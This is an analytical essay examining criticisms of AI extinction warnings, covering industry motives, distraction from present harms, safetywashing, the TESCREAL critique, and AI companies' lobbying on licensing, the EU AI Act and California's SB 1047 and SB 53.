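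Meta and most other large technology companies have played down the danger. When asked in 2016 whether the fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos called the idea overhyped in 2018. In June 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Wired that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving soon. Later that year Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the New Yorker that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and all nine had outperformed the American stock market. Of their leaders, only Musk had said outright that AI could cause human extinction.

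This record is hard to reconcile with Ball's view, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, that the industry imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. Bostrom published his argument in 2003, when no such industry existed, and the industry's richest companies have mostly tried to calm people down, as companies with a dangerous product usually do. Tobacco and energy firms, for example, spent decades playing down the harm they caused.

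However, a narrower charge remains plausible, that a reputation for taking danger seriously might help a new laboratory attract investors and researchers. Meta and Amazon can pay for most of their AI work from existing businesses, while a new laboratory has to persuade people to fund or join it. Such a reputation might help it stand out from Google, but only as long as most rivals lacked one.

Altman's statements partly fit this narrower charge. In February 2015, while he was planning OpenAI, he called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2023 he told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." In September 2024, while OpenAI was raising $6.6 billion, he published an essay that described AI's future benefits and mentioned no harm except disruption to jobs. If he had thought fear attracted investors, he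 would have had reason to keep warning of extinction during the fundraising.

Some effective altruists suspect that Altman warned of extinction when he needed money and talent from people who feared it, and stopped when the warnings became inconvenient. He may instead have changed his mind as he saw how his models behaved. Either way, OpenAI raised its largest sums up to then with an optimistic message. The warnings returned in 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering stock market listings, and Serazio finds the timing suspicious. The timing alone proves little, because AI systems had also become far more capable by then.

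### The charge of distraction

The other main criticism does not depend on whether anyone makes money from the warnings. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that companies "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". The harms they want regulators to examine include:

- wrongful arrests and growing surveillance
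- discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care
- wage theft by software that manages workers
- training data taken from artists and authors without payment
- the badly paid and often traumatic work of labelling toxic material

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute where Hanna works, thinks the exaggeration is itself harmful. She told Merchant's readers that claims of "human-competitive intelligence" cause one of the biggest harms of language models. Merchant also names Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher who now runs the messaging service Signal, among those who say that an abstract fear of killer machines misses the real problems. Kyunghyun Cho of New York University complained to VentureBeat that talk of extinction was "sucking the air out of the room". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors of the journal *Nature*, who wrote in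 June 2023 that such "[f]earmongering narratives" were "not constructive". Gebru connects the problem to the beliefs of AI safety's funders, which she and Émile Torres group under the acronym TESCREAL.

Bender and Hanna base their case partly on the claim that language models cannot reason, which has become harder to defend since they published it in early 2024. But the present harms they list don't depend on that claim. A faulty face match can lead police to arrest the wrong man whether or not language models can reason. The question to settle is whether people who hear warnings of extinction then care less about such harms.

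### Three survey experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of extinction crowd out concern about present harms in experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through an online survey platform. They randomly divided each sample into four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

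Everyone then rated various outcomes. The table compares people who had read the extinction headlines with the control group. The *P* value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it upwards because they were testing many hypotheses, which makes false alarms more likely. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
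|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| How serious immediate harms would be | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| How likely immediate harms are within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
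| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

The fall of 0.42 in the second study is the best evidence for distraction, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi ran the third study partly to check such results with a larger sample, and the effect disappeared. Their title is slightly stronger than one failed replication justifies, but the evidence is now against the claim that a few alarming headlines make the public forget about bias.

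The result is also relevant to whether extinction warnings sell AI products. Extinction stories do make people think AI is more capable of causing catastrophe. An experiment on business customers could test whether that makes them want to buy it.

Surveys of this kind can't settle what the critics care about most. Participants answered immediately after reading five headlines, whereas the public has had years of coverage. They could also give both kinds of harm a high rating without having to choose between them. A parliamentary committee with time for three hearings does have to choose, as does a foundation with $10 million to give away. People can worry about one danger without worrying less about another, but time and money spent on one can't be spent on the other.

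### Lawmakers and research money

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give the most careful treatment of the evidence on institutions in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They reconstruct the distraction argument from what critics have said in the press. As they read it, the argument is that talk of extinction increases investment and hype, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. For each supposed effect, they ask whether it happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

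Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than warnings of extinction, and that it also explains the growth in worry. Executives were prominent in policy debates, as they are in most industries, because they have money and power. Whether or not companies steer discussion towards the future, they also have to respond when a present failure embarrasses them. In February 2024 Google's chief executive called the biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline.

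Politicians also addressed present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because it did not address the dangers of smaller models. A year later the state passed a safety law for the largest developers, so its legislators acted on both present harms and catastrophic risk.

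Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter calling for a pause, so he has a stake in the answer. The larger weakness is that examples of laws on deepfakes show only that extinction did not take up all of the politicians' attention, not how many more such laws there would have been otherwise. Extinction did take up some of their attention. *Big bang, low bar* notes that the subject reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament within months. The British government's AI summit in November 2023 emphasised it. Swoboda and colleagues consider this natural at an international meeting, just as climate summits put global warming ahead of habitat loss.

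They cite a 2023 analysis which found that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding. That could be true even if ethics work was heavily crowded out. If ethics groups received $10 million a year out of $20 million for all work on AI's harms, and the total then grew to $100 million while their part stayed the same, their share would fall from half to a tenth without any group losing a grant. Whether they were crowded out depends on where the additional $80 million would otherwise have gone. Much of the money for AI safety came from effective altruists who were also considering malaria nets and pandemic preparedness. If they had never heard of AI risk, they would probably have funded those causes rather than research on biased algorithms.

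Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms is largely unsupported, but they accept that some trade-offs exist. Removing bias from training data reduces a present harm but may do nothing to control a system that escapes its makers, and time an engineer spends on one problem can't be spent on the other. The present evidence therefore counts against a large and general distraction, but particular agencies, laboratories or funders may still have made such trade-offs.

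### Safetywashing and the word "safety"

A related problem arises when a company's safety budget pays for work it would have done anyway. Safetywashing means presenting ordinary commercial or capability work as progress on safety. Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, tested for it statistically in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined many language models' results on standard tests of ability into a single capability score, then checked how closely the models' results on various safety tests followed that score.

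Scores on many of the safety tests studied closely tracked models' general capability. A test of truthfulness, for example, may reward a model for knowing more facts. A company could then train a larger model, do no work on honesty, and still report an improvement in safety. On other tests, including one of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked less safe. The models studied are now long out of date, so the list of suspect tests is mainly of historical interest. But the same method can be applied to any new test, and when a company announces that its latest model is its safest, outsiders can fairly ask whether the improvement reflects more than greater capability.

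In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) studied the language of 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 of its research publications, dating from December 2015 to July 2025. They grouped related words into 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safely" and "safety" counted as one, and tracked each concept by year. They then used software to sort common phrases into themes. They also read the texts that mentioned ethics and recorded where the word appeared and what purpose it served.

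In 2024 OpenAI's web articles used "safe" and related words 687 times, "risk" 386 times and "ethics" seven times. Only 16 of the 424 articles contained any form of the word "ethics", and 11 of those used it once. One of the articles that used it most announced that OpenAI had hired a chief compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber included the word. Seven of 52 research articles that OpenAI had filed under "Ethics & Safety" mentioned ethics in the text. The word was more common in research publications, appearing in 31 of the 180 checked. Two of the three papers that used it most had co-authors from outside the company.

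Wilfley and colleagues see this as evidence of "ethics washing", in which a company uses moral language to protect its reputation without accepting any limits. They argue that a vocabulary of safety favours engineers and compliance staff over social scientists and the communities that AI affects. They may be right about whom it favours, but a company that hardly ever mentions ethics is an odd example of ethics washing, and if anything it is now the language of "safety" that protects its reputation.

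Counting words can also mislead. "Policy" appeared 143 times in OpenAI's articles in 2017, more than in any later year, because engineers use the word for the rule by which a program chooses its next action. The use of "safety" has grown partly because OpenAI applies the word to more things, from preventing extinction to checking for harmful images. An OpenAI article about protecting children from sexual exploitation counts towards "safety", although it concerns the kind of present harm that Bender and Hanna want companies to address.

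## The charge that longtermism serves a technological elite

Some critics object to talk of extinction mainly because of the ideas behind it, and less because it serves as advertising or a distraction. They say these ideas belong to a small group of rich people who have decided what humanity's future should be. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the best-known version of this case in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the journal First Monday in April 2024. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a long reply in the magazine Asterisk, Brennan writes that Torres used to be a longtermist and came to think the view deeply harmful.

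The acronym covers seven movements or beliefs, which Brennan defines roughly as follows:

- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to enhance themselves, for example by living indefinitely.
- **Extropianism:** people should settle space and create, or become, many kinds of "posthuman" minds.
- **Singularitarianism:** humans will build a superhuman intelligence in the medium-term future.
- **Cosmism:** nearly the same as extropianism.
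- **Rationalism:** a community, founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to improve how people reason and decide.
- **Effective altruism:** a community that uses reason and evidence to do as much good as possible.
- **Longtermism:** the long-term effects of our actions are among the most important considerations in ethics.

According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres studied the writings of leading figures, journalists' investigations of who funded whom, and histories of eugenics. They argue that the seven ideologies share people and ideas, and that all descend from twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, these ideologies motivate the race to build AGI, and their followers fund it. They also argue that nobody can test AGI for safety because it has no defined purpose, so companies that claim to be protecting humanity are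 selling it unsafe products.

### What Yudkowsky and Andreessen share

The movements do overlap. Peter Thiel funded the Singularity Summit, where Demis Hassabis went to find him, and Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist, probably supplied most of Anthropic's early money. Gebru and Torres place Elon Musk and Sam Altman in several of the seven groups.

But Gebru and Torres's bundle also includes people who oppose each other, such as Yudkowsky and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to build an AGI that won't wipe out humanity, and he wants an indefinite halt to AI research. Andreessen thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that people who delay it will be to blame for deaths.

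Brennan accepts that the label can help outsiders. Both men assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. A medieval peasant who heard Republicans and Democrats argue would likewise notice that both believe in elections. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist, for example, can fear AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets.

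Torres answers that effective altruists and "effective accelerationists", who want AI developed as fast as possible, have visions of the future that are "more or less identical", a remark quoted by DAIR, Gebru's research institute. That may well be true of the distant future that many members of both groups hope for, but it is much less useful for deciding what to do next year, because Yudkowsky would close the laboratories and Andreessen would remove restraints on them.

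People from these circles are also among the companies' most determined opponents. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 pause letter, yet an earlier version of DAIR's page on the paper listed a $665 million gift to that institute as TESCREAL money. In 2026 Holly Elmore of PauseAI US spoke at a protest called Stop the AI Race, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. So some TESCREAL money pays for attempts to stop the companies rather than for building AGI.

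### An ancestry in eugenics

Gebru and Torres describe two waves of eugenics. Francis Galton started the first in the nineteenth century, and his followers tried to improve the "human stock" by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to change people's traits within a single generation. Transhumanism connects the two. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, according to Globaia's guide to their paper.

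Even if this lineage is accurate, it doesn't show whether AI is dangerous or whether future people matter. Galton also pioneered statistical correlation, but that is no reason to reject a correlation between smoking and cancer. The fear of AI also has other origins. In a 1960 essay quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of "the dominance of the machine". He was writing about how to control machines that outgrow their designers' limitations, not about eugenics.

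Gebru and Torres also say that the discriminatory attitudes of the first eugenicists remain "pervasive" in these communities today. Their evidence includes offensive remarks by leading figures, a general preoccupation with intelligence, and support for Charles Murray, a political scientist known for his claims about race and IQ.

If the critics are right about present attitudes, the history hardly matters, because people who rank human worth by intelligence would be poor judges of what benefits everyone. But quotations from prominent members can't show how common this attitude is among thousands of others. A survey could test whether it is "pervasive". The quotations also don't show that the attitude changed what a company built, which a study of design decisions could test.

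### Whether these ideas drive the race

To support the claim about money, Gebru and Torres name eight current or former billionaires who subscribe to these ideologies or share their vision of the future, including Musk, Thiel, Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. They say these people have together put tens of billions of dollars into the ideologies.

The early history of the three companies supports the critics. Thiel was DeepMind's largest early investor, several of these men pledged money to OpenAI, and Tallinn led Anthropic's first round. Without investors who already took AGI seriously, some of these companies might never have started.

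The later history does not support the charge. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have since invested far more than the early backers did. They have ordinary commercial reasons to spend, and they would probably continue even if no longtermists worked in the industry.

Gebru and Torres anticipate part of this objection. They concede that "not everyone associated with the goal of building AGI subscribes to these worldviews", but say that the ideologies still drive the race. That is possible, since people can join a race without sharing the beliefs of those who began it. But if the claim is compatible with any number of participants who don't hold these views, it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

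Longtermism is also an odd reason to move quickly, because Nick Bostrom put safety far ahead of speed in his original argument. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, recognises that longtermism can be used to motivate criticism of AGI or to present AGI as necessary for humanity's long-term future. Gebru and Torres stress the second use, and point out that many people who warn of catastrophe also say the benefits are worth the risk.

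Torres also worries that people who expect paradise will sacrifice anyone who stands in its way. If the end is that valuable, Torres asks, "what exactly is off the table"? Brennan answers that longtermists mostly treat such conclusions as paradoxes to escape, and that large effective altruist funders still support people alive today. Effective altruists also universally condemned Bankman-Fried's fraud.

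Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it whether or not they accept longtermism, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. Brennan is right if the risk is high, but if it is low, where the money should go can depend on whether one accepts longtermism, so Torres has reason to keep arguing about it.

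### A product with no defined use

The strongest part of the argument is that undefined systems "cannot be appropriately tested for safety", in the words of the paper's abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society. This point doesn't depend on anything about eugenics. Engineers testing software that finds tumours in chest scans can specify which patients and scanners it is for, decide how many missed tumours would be acceptable, and measure how many it misses. They can't do this for a system meant to perform any intellectual task, because nobody can list all its uses or say in advance what failure would look like in each.

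Anthropic's inconclusive tests of dangerous biological knowledge give this some support.

But the premise supports a weaker conclusion than Gebru and Torres draw. Evaluators can test a general system for particular dangers, such as helping someone break into a power company's network, and the developer can limit who uses it and for what. These tests are informative, but they can't establish that the system is safe in general, so a company that makes that claim is going beyond its evidence.

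Gebru and Torres add that building such systems consumes enormous resources, and that the environmental damage harms marginalized groups most. They also say that the risk framing lets companies "describe themselves as 'AI safety' organizations" while making unsafe products and centralizing power. This last charge doesn't depend on a hidden ideology either, since it would apply to any company whose reputation for safety made people less likely to examine its products.

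They propose building "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. A company that took this advice would have to give up on AGI. Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Yudkowsky, one of the bundle's most prominent members, also wants companies to give up on AGI, although he and Torres disagree about almost everything else.

### A community with its own forums, forecasts and prizes

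A more modest version of the charge is that a small community came to decide what counts as a risk and who counts as an expert. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied this community in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, also in First Monday. They call it an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They examined its web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

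They describe an imaginary computer science student who wants to act ethically. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and follows online debates about AI and the future. The debates persuade her to work on AI risk, so she takes a job building language models at a technology company. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the same forums. At each step, she gets her friends, evidence and career from people who share the community's assumptions. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund paid to expand many of the groups that make this path possible.

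Members of the community risk mistaking agreement among themselves for independent confirmation, even if none of them is a eugenicist or a liar. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which draws on the study, says that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes that researchers publish their materials so that outsiders can challenge them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly argues that by working outside universities, these researchers avoided academia's drawbacks but may have lost some of its strengths.

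Ahmed and colleagues deliberately described only one community, so they can't show that it is more closed than its critics' community. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2026) compared the two by mapping who co-wrote 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with other ethics researchers, so both groups collaborate mostly among themselves.

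The two fields aren't completely separate, since about half of the authors with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both. But 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the fields.

### Whose harm counts as a safety problem

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) examines what AI safety and AI ethics researchers study. It uses language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by their titles and abstracts. Between 2020 and 2025, safety grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers, while ethics stayed between 5% and 7%. The table compares the papers classified as safety with those classified as ethics.

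| | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Rely on automated measurements | 94% | 69% |
| Use studies of people | 1% | 11% |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0 papers | 77 papers |

Silva and Oduro acknowledge that some of these results follow from their definitions, because they classified research on social bias as ethics unless its main concern was the safety of advanced systems. They therefore also checked the vocabulary of all 254 papers about race, regardless of category. Only three described racial harm as a safety problem. Several of the others had found that measures such as toxicity filters harmed speakers of African American English, so even harm caused by a safety measure was rarely called a safety problem.

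Only 28 of the safety papers they counted, or 1.3%, were mainly about keeping AI systems under control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Most were ordinary engineering research on how models work internally, how to attack them and how to train them to behave. This fits badly with the idea that longtermists have taken over the field, though the count covers only papers at major conferences, and the community also publishes a good deal on its own forums.

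The choice of definition affects what the companies' safety frameworks cover. Silva and Oduro report that most of these frameworks set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not for discrimination. A model that systematically disadvantaged Black job applicants would not trigger any safeguards under those frameworks. Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks do cover discrimination, so companies can write such rules. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find that researchers and organisations in the field often talk as if AI safety meant something narrower than preventing any harm from AI.

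A narrow definition of safety isn't necessarily a sign of prejudice. Discrimination law already gives rejected job applicants some protection, whereas few laws cover a model that escapes its developer's control, and the two problems may need separate rules. But this doesn't justify a company using the narrow definition to choose its work and the broad one to promote itself as responsible.

### AlgorithmWatch's objection to AGI as destiny

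In their 2025 position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Michele Loi, Müller and Spielkamp accept that AI poses serious long-term risks and agree with longtermists that future people matter, but they reject AGI as the sole focus. They argue that if everyone assumes AGI is coming, public debate narrows to how to make it obey human values and leaves out questions such as which systems people want, who should build them and under what limits.

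Loi and colleagues also think longtermist calculations favour dangers that are easy to model, such as a machine escaping control, which involves few steps. Human rights violations could lead to catastrophe through more steps, by weakening democracies, which could then fail to cooperate to prevent it. Someone who cares only about survival should therefore care about human rights too. Loi and colleagues say this path is comparably plausible, though they admit that showing a bias against such cases would take more research.

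They are less fair when they say longtermists cannot treat present harms as comparably important. This applies to strong longtermism, but not to the weaker view that William MacAskill prefers to promote. They also say that longtermist ethics conveniently focuses on risks that don't threaten current business models. Talking about extinction doesn't hurt a company, but a pause in AI development would threaten its whole business, and even strict biology filters have lost Anthropic some customers' goodwill.

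As evidence of influence, critics cite an Open Philanthropy fellowship that placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich was later one of the four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. A placement like this gives a funder access, but it doesn't show what the fellow changed. Frazier (2024) noted in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* that the senators' plan, published in May 2024, made headlines for its focus on innovation, although it had a section on risks.

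AlgorithmWatch wants governments to focus on power, rights and accountability instead of AGI. Its work includes assessments of how AI systems affect fundamental rights, and tests which found that chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation often failed to protect regional candidates in Germany. Such work helps people now and may also build institutions that can handle more powerful systems later.

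### How two chief executives write about the future

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) examined how company leaders claim authority over the future. Barkett closely read two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, and found that they share the same four rhetorical moves.

| Barkett's name for the move | What the writer does | Example |
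|---|---|---|
| Self-exemption | Criticises grand prophecies, then makes one | Amodei dislikes leaders who talk like "a prophet", then suggests AI could double the human lifespan |
| Teleological naturalization | Presents AGI as history's next stage, not as something companies chose to build | Altman sums up years of decisions and investment as "deep learning worked" |
| Qualified acknowledgment | Admits a problem and at once plays it down | Altman expects jobs to change but has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do" |
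| Implicit indispensability | Makes the company necessary to the future without treating it as a business | Neither essay mentions competitors, revenue or investors |

The first example is also relevant to the TESCREAL argument. Amodei wrote that he wanted to avoid "sci-fi baggage" such as uploaded minds and space exploration. Barkett thinks this changed only the presentation, since Amodei's predictions are nearly as radical. But curing diseases and raising incomes in Africa would help people who are alive now or soon will be, and neither requires longtermism. Barkett's better point is that people in poor countries appear in both essays as the main beneficiaries of AI but have no part in deciding how companies develop it.

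Barkett argues that the two leaders write alike because their companies hold similar positions, not only because of their personalities or strategies. Two essays can't establish this. They appeared within weeks of each other, so imitation or a shared audience might explain the likeness, and Barkett acknowledges that such factors may have contributed. The study doesn't include a similar company whose leader writes differently, or evidence of how readers reacted. Both men have also published warnings, which a sample of two optimistic essays leaves out.

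The essays also fit the pattern less closely than the table suggests. Barkett's example of self-exemption in Altman's essay is his remark that AI's story will not be "entirely positive", followed by an assurance that the upside is tremendous. This is hard to distinguish from qualified acknowledgment, so only Amodei's essay clearly contains all four moves.

### When a duty to humanity becomes a reason to build

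Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, describes how appeals to moral duty can help raise money. Ordinary hype promises results soon, and investors lose interest when the product disappoints. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at a vague future date, so investment continues because nobody can check the promise in the meantime.

If AGI could save or destroy humanity, then building it well becomes a moral obligation, and investors can present extreme financial risks as a service to everyone. OpenAI has written that it wants AGI to be "an amplifier of humanity" and that it must navigate "massive risks" on the way. Andreessen goes further and says that slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder".

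Belsunces Gonçalves calls Andreessen's argument longtermist, but the deaths Andreessen lists, from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, are of people whom AI might save fairly soon. Bostrom's 2026 calculation for people already alive shows that the duty to hurry is easier to defend without longtermism. Belsunces Gonçalves also assumes that AGI isn't technically feasible, which AI's progress since the paper was written has made much harder to believe.

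The account of duty doesn't need that assumption, however, and it fits Anthropic as well as OpenAI. A company can argue that it must build AI because the benefits are so great, or that careful people must build it first because the dangers are so great. When both arguments lead to the same decision, the duty restrains the company only if the company has said in advance when building would be wrong. OpenAI's Charter once named such a case and Anthropic's current policy names two, but none is a close race against a reckless competitor.

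## Lobbying for AI laws and the charge of regulatory capture

OpenAI and Anthropic have asked governments to regulate them. Many critics think these requests are self-serving, and that warnings of catastrophe help the companies get rules that suit them. They call this regulatory capture, where a regulated industry, or one company in it, shapes the rules to its own advantage.

### How a safety law can protect large companies

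Some compliance costs are about the same however large a company is. Suppose a law requires tests, audits and reports that cost $20 million a year. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.04% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 40%. Lawmakers can avoid most of this problem by exempting small companies. If the law covered only companies with annual revenue above $500 million, no covered company would spend more than 4% of its revenue on compliance.

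A licensing system could harm competition more, because a newcomer could not sell anything until an official approved its model. Developers of open models, which anyone can download and alter, would find it especially hard to promise that nobody will misuse their models.

A company can also gain from a weak federal law that overrides stronger state laws. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress is most likely to regulate when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than any single federal rule. When companies choose and pay the evaluators who check their models, an evaluator who finds few problems may get more work.

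These advantages don't prove that a company is insincere. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers because the bans increased their own sales. An AI company can likewise support regulation both on principle and because it benefits.

To assess a charge of regulatory capture, it helps to look at whether a company supports rules that could stop its own products, whether it wants small rivals exempted, and whether it asks for the same things in private as in public. Its competitors' reactions also matter, because if a law protected the big AI companies from newcomers, most of those companies should want it.

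### Altman's licensing agency and OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency could revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. A week later OpenAI wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build less powerful models without such regulation. That exemption weakens the charge of regulatory capture. But OpenAI already had one of the most powerful models, so it would have been well placed to get a licence and to advise on where to set the threshold.

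In October 2023 Yann LeCun of Meta accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. Meta had its own interest in the matter, because it let people download its models, which would have made licensing rules harder for it to comply with.

OpenAI had meanwhile asked for lighter rules in Europe. Citing documents released by the European Commission, Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied officials over the EU's AI Act in 2022. The company opposed automatically classing general-purpose systems as "high-risk", a category with heavy legal duties, and argued that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he took this back within days.

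The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, gives developers of such models separate duties instead of putting the models in the high-risk category by default. The duties are stricter for models that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter treatment, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI influenced this result.

OpenAI could answer, without contradicting itself, that it wanted licences for dangerous future systems and lighter rules for the models of 2022. That position became harder to defend in May 2025, when its models were far more powerful and Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Congress had not created the agency he proposed, and he no longer seemed to want it. Because he gave up on licences so easily, OpenAI looks less like a company trying to keep out rivals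 than one that supports strict rules while they are distant and opposes those that would soon apply to its products.

### The fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of the money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy helped start in 2022. Critics told Politico that the fellows were part of a network steering Congress towards distant risks and licensing rules that would favour companies with ties to Open Philanthropy, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

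Open Philanthropy and Horizon replied that the programme supplied technical knowledge the government lacked, and that they did not push fellows towards particular policies. Congressional offices have few technical staff and often accept fellows paid by outside groups, including scientific societies. However, Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, still held shares in Anthropic at the time, so he could have profited from rules that helped the company. The critics' case would be stronger if such rules had followed, but Congress passed no licensing law.

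### California's two bills

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers to write safety plans for models that cost over $100 million to train, and to be able to shut those models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI said the federal government should regulate these risks instead.

Anthropic asked for the bill to focus on "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", according to the LessWrong post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*. The state would punish companies that caused catastrophes instead of telling them how to prevent one, which would have left Anthropic freer to choose its own precautions. But a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth, and a large enough catastrophe might leave nobody to sue it. Wiener accepted several of the company's suggestions, and Amodei then told Governor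 Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, says that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047, but this overlooks the company's later letter to Newsom. Amodei gave his own account in December 2026, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). He said he had believed that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral, so he drafted several alternative structures for the bill, wrote most of the company's letter on amendments and called Newsom.

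Amodei had unusual access and used it to make the bill less strict. But the larger companies fought the bill, even though it exempted nearly all their small competitors from its costs. This is the opposite of the simplest version of the capture argument, in which large companies support regulation because it burdens smaller ones.

Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse it, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. OpenAI had asked California to let companies comply by following federal or European arrangements.

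In its endorsement, Anthropic said the law would "formalize practices" that it and other leading developers already followed, and it welcomed the exemptions for start-ups. So the law required Anthropic to change little and was unlikely to drive out small rivals.

SB 53 also did less to hold Anthropic to its promises than the law's supporters might have hoped. In December 2025 Anthropic wrote that the law ensured that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". But the company put its legal obligations in a separate compliance document and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Two months later, it openly removed that policy's general promise to stop.

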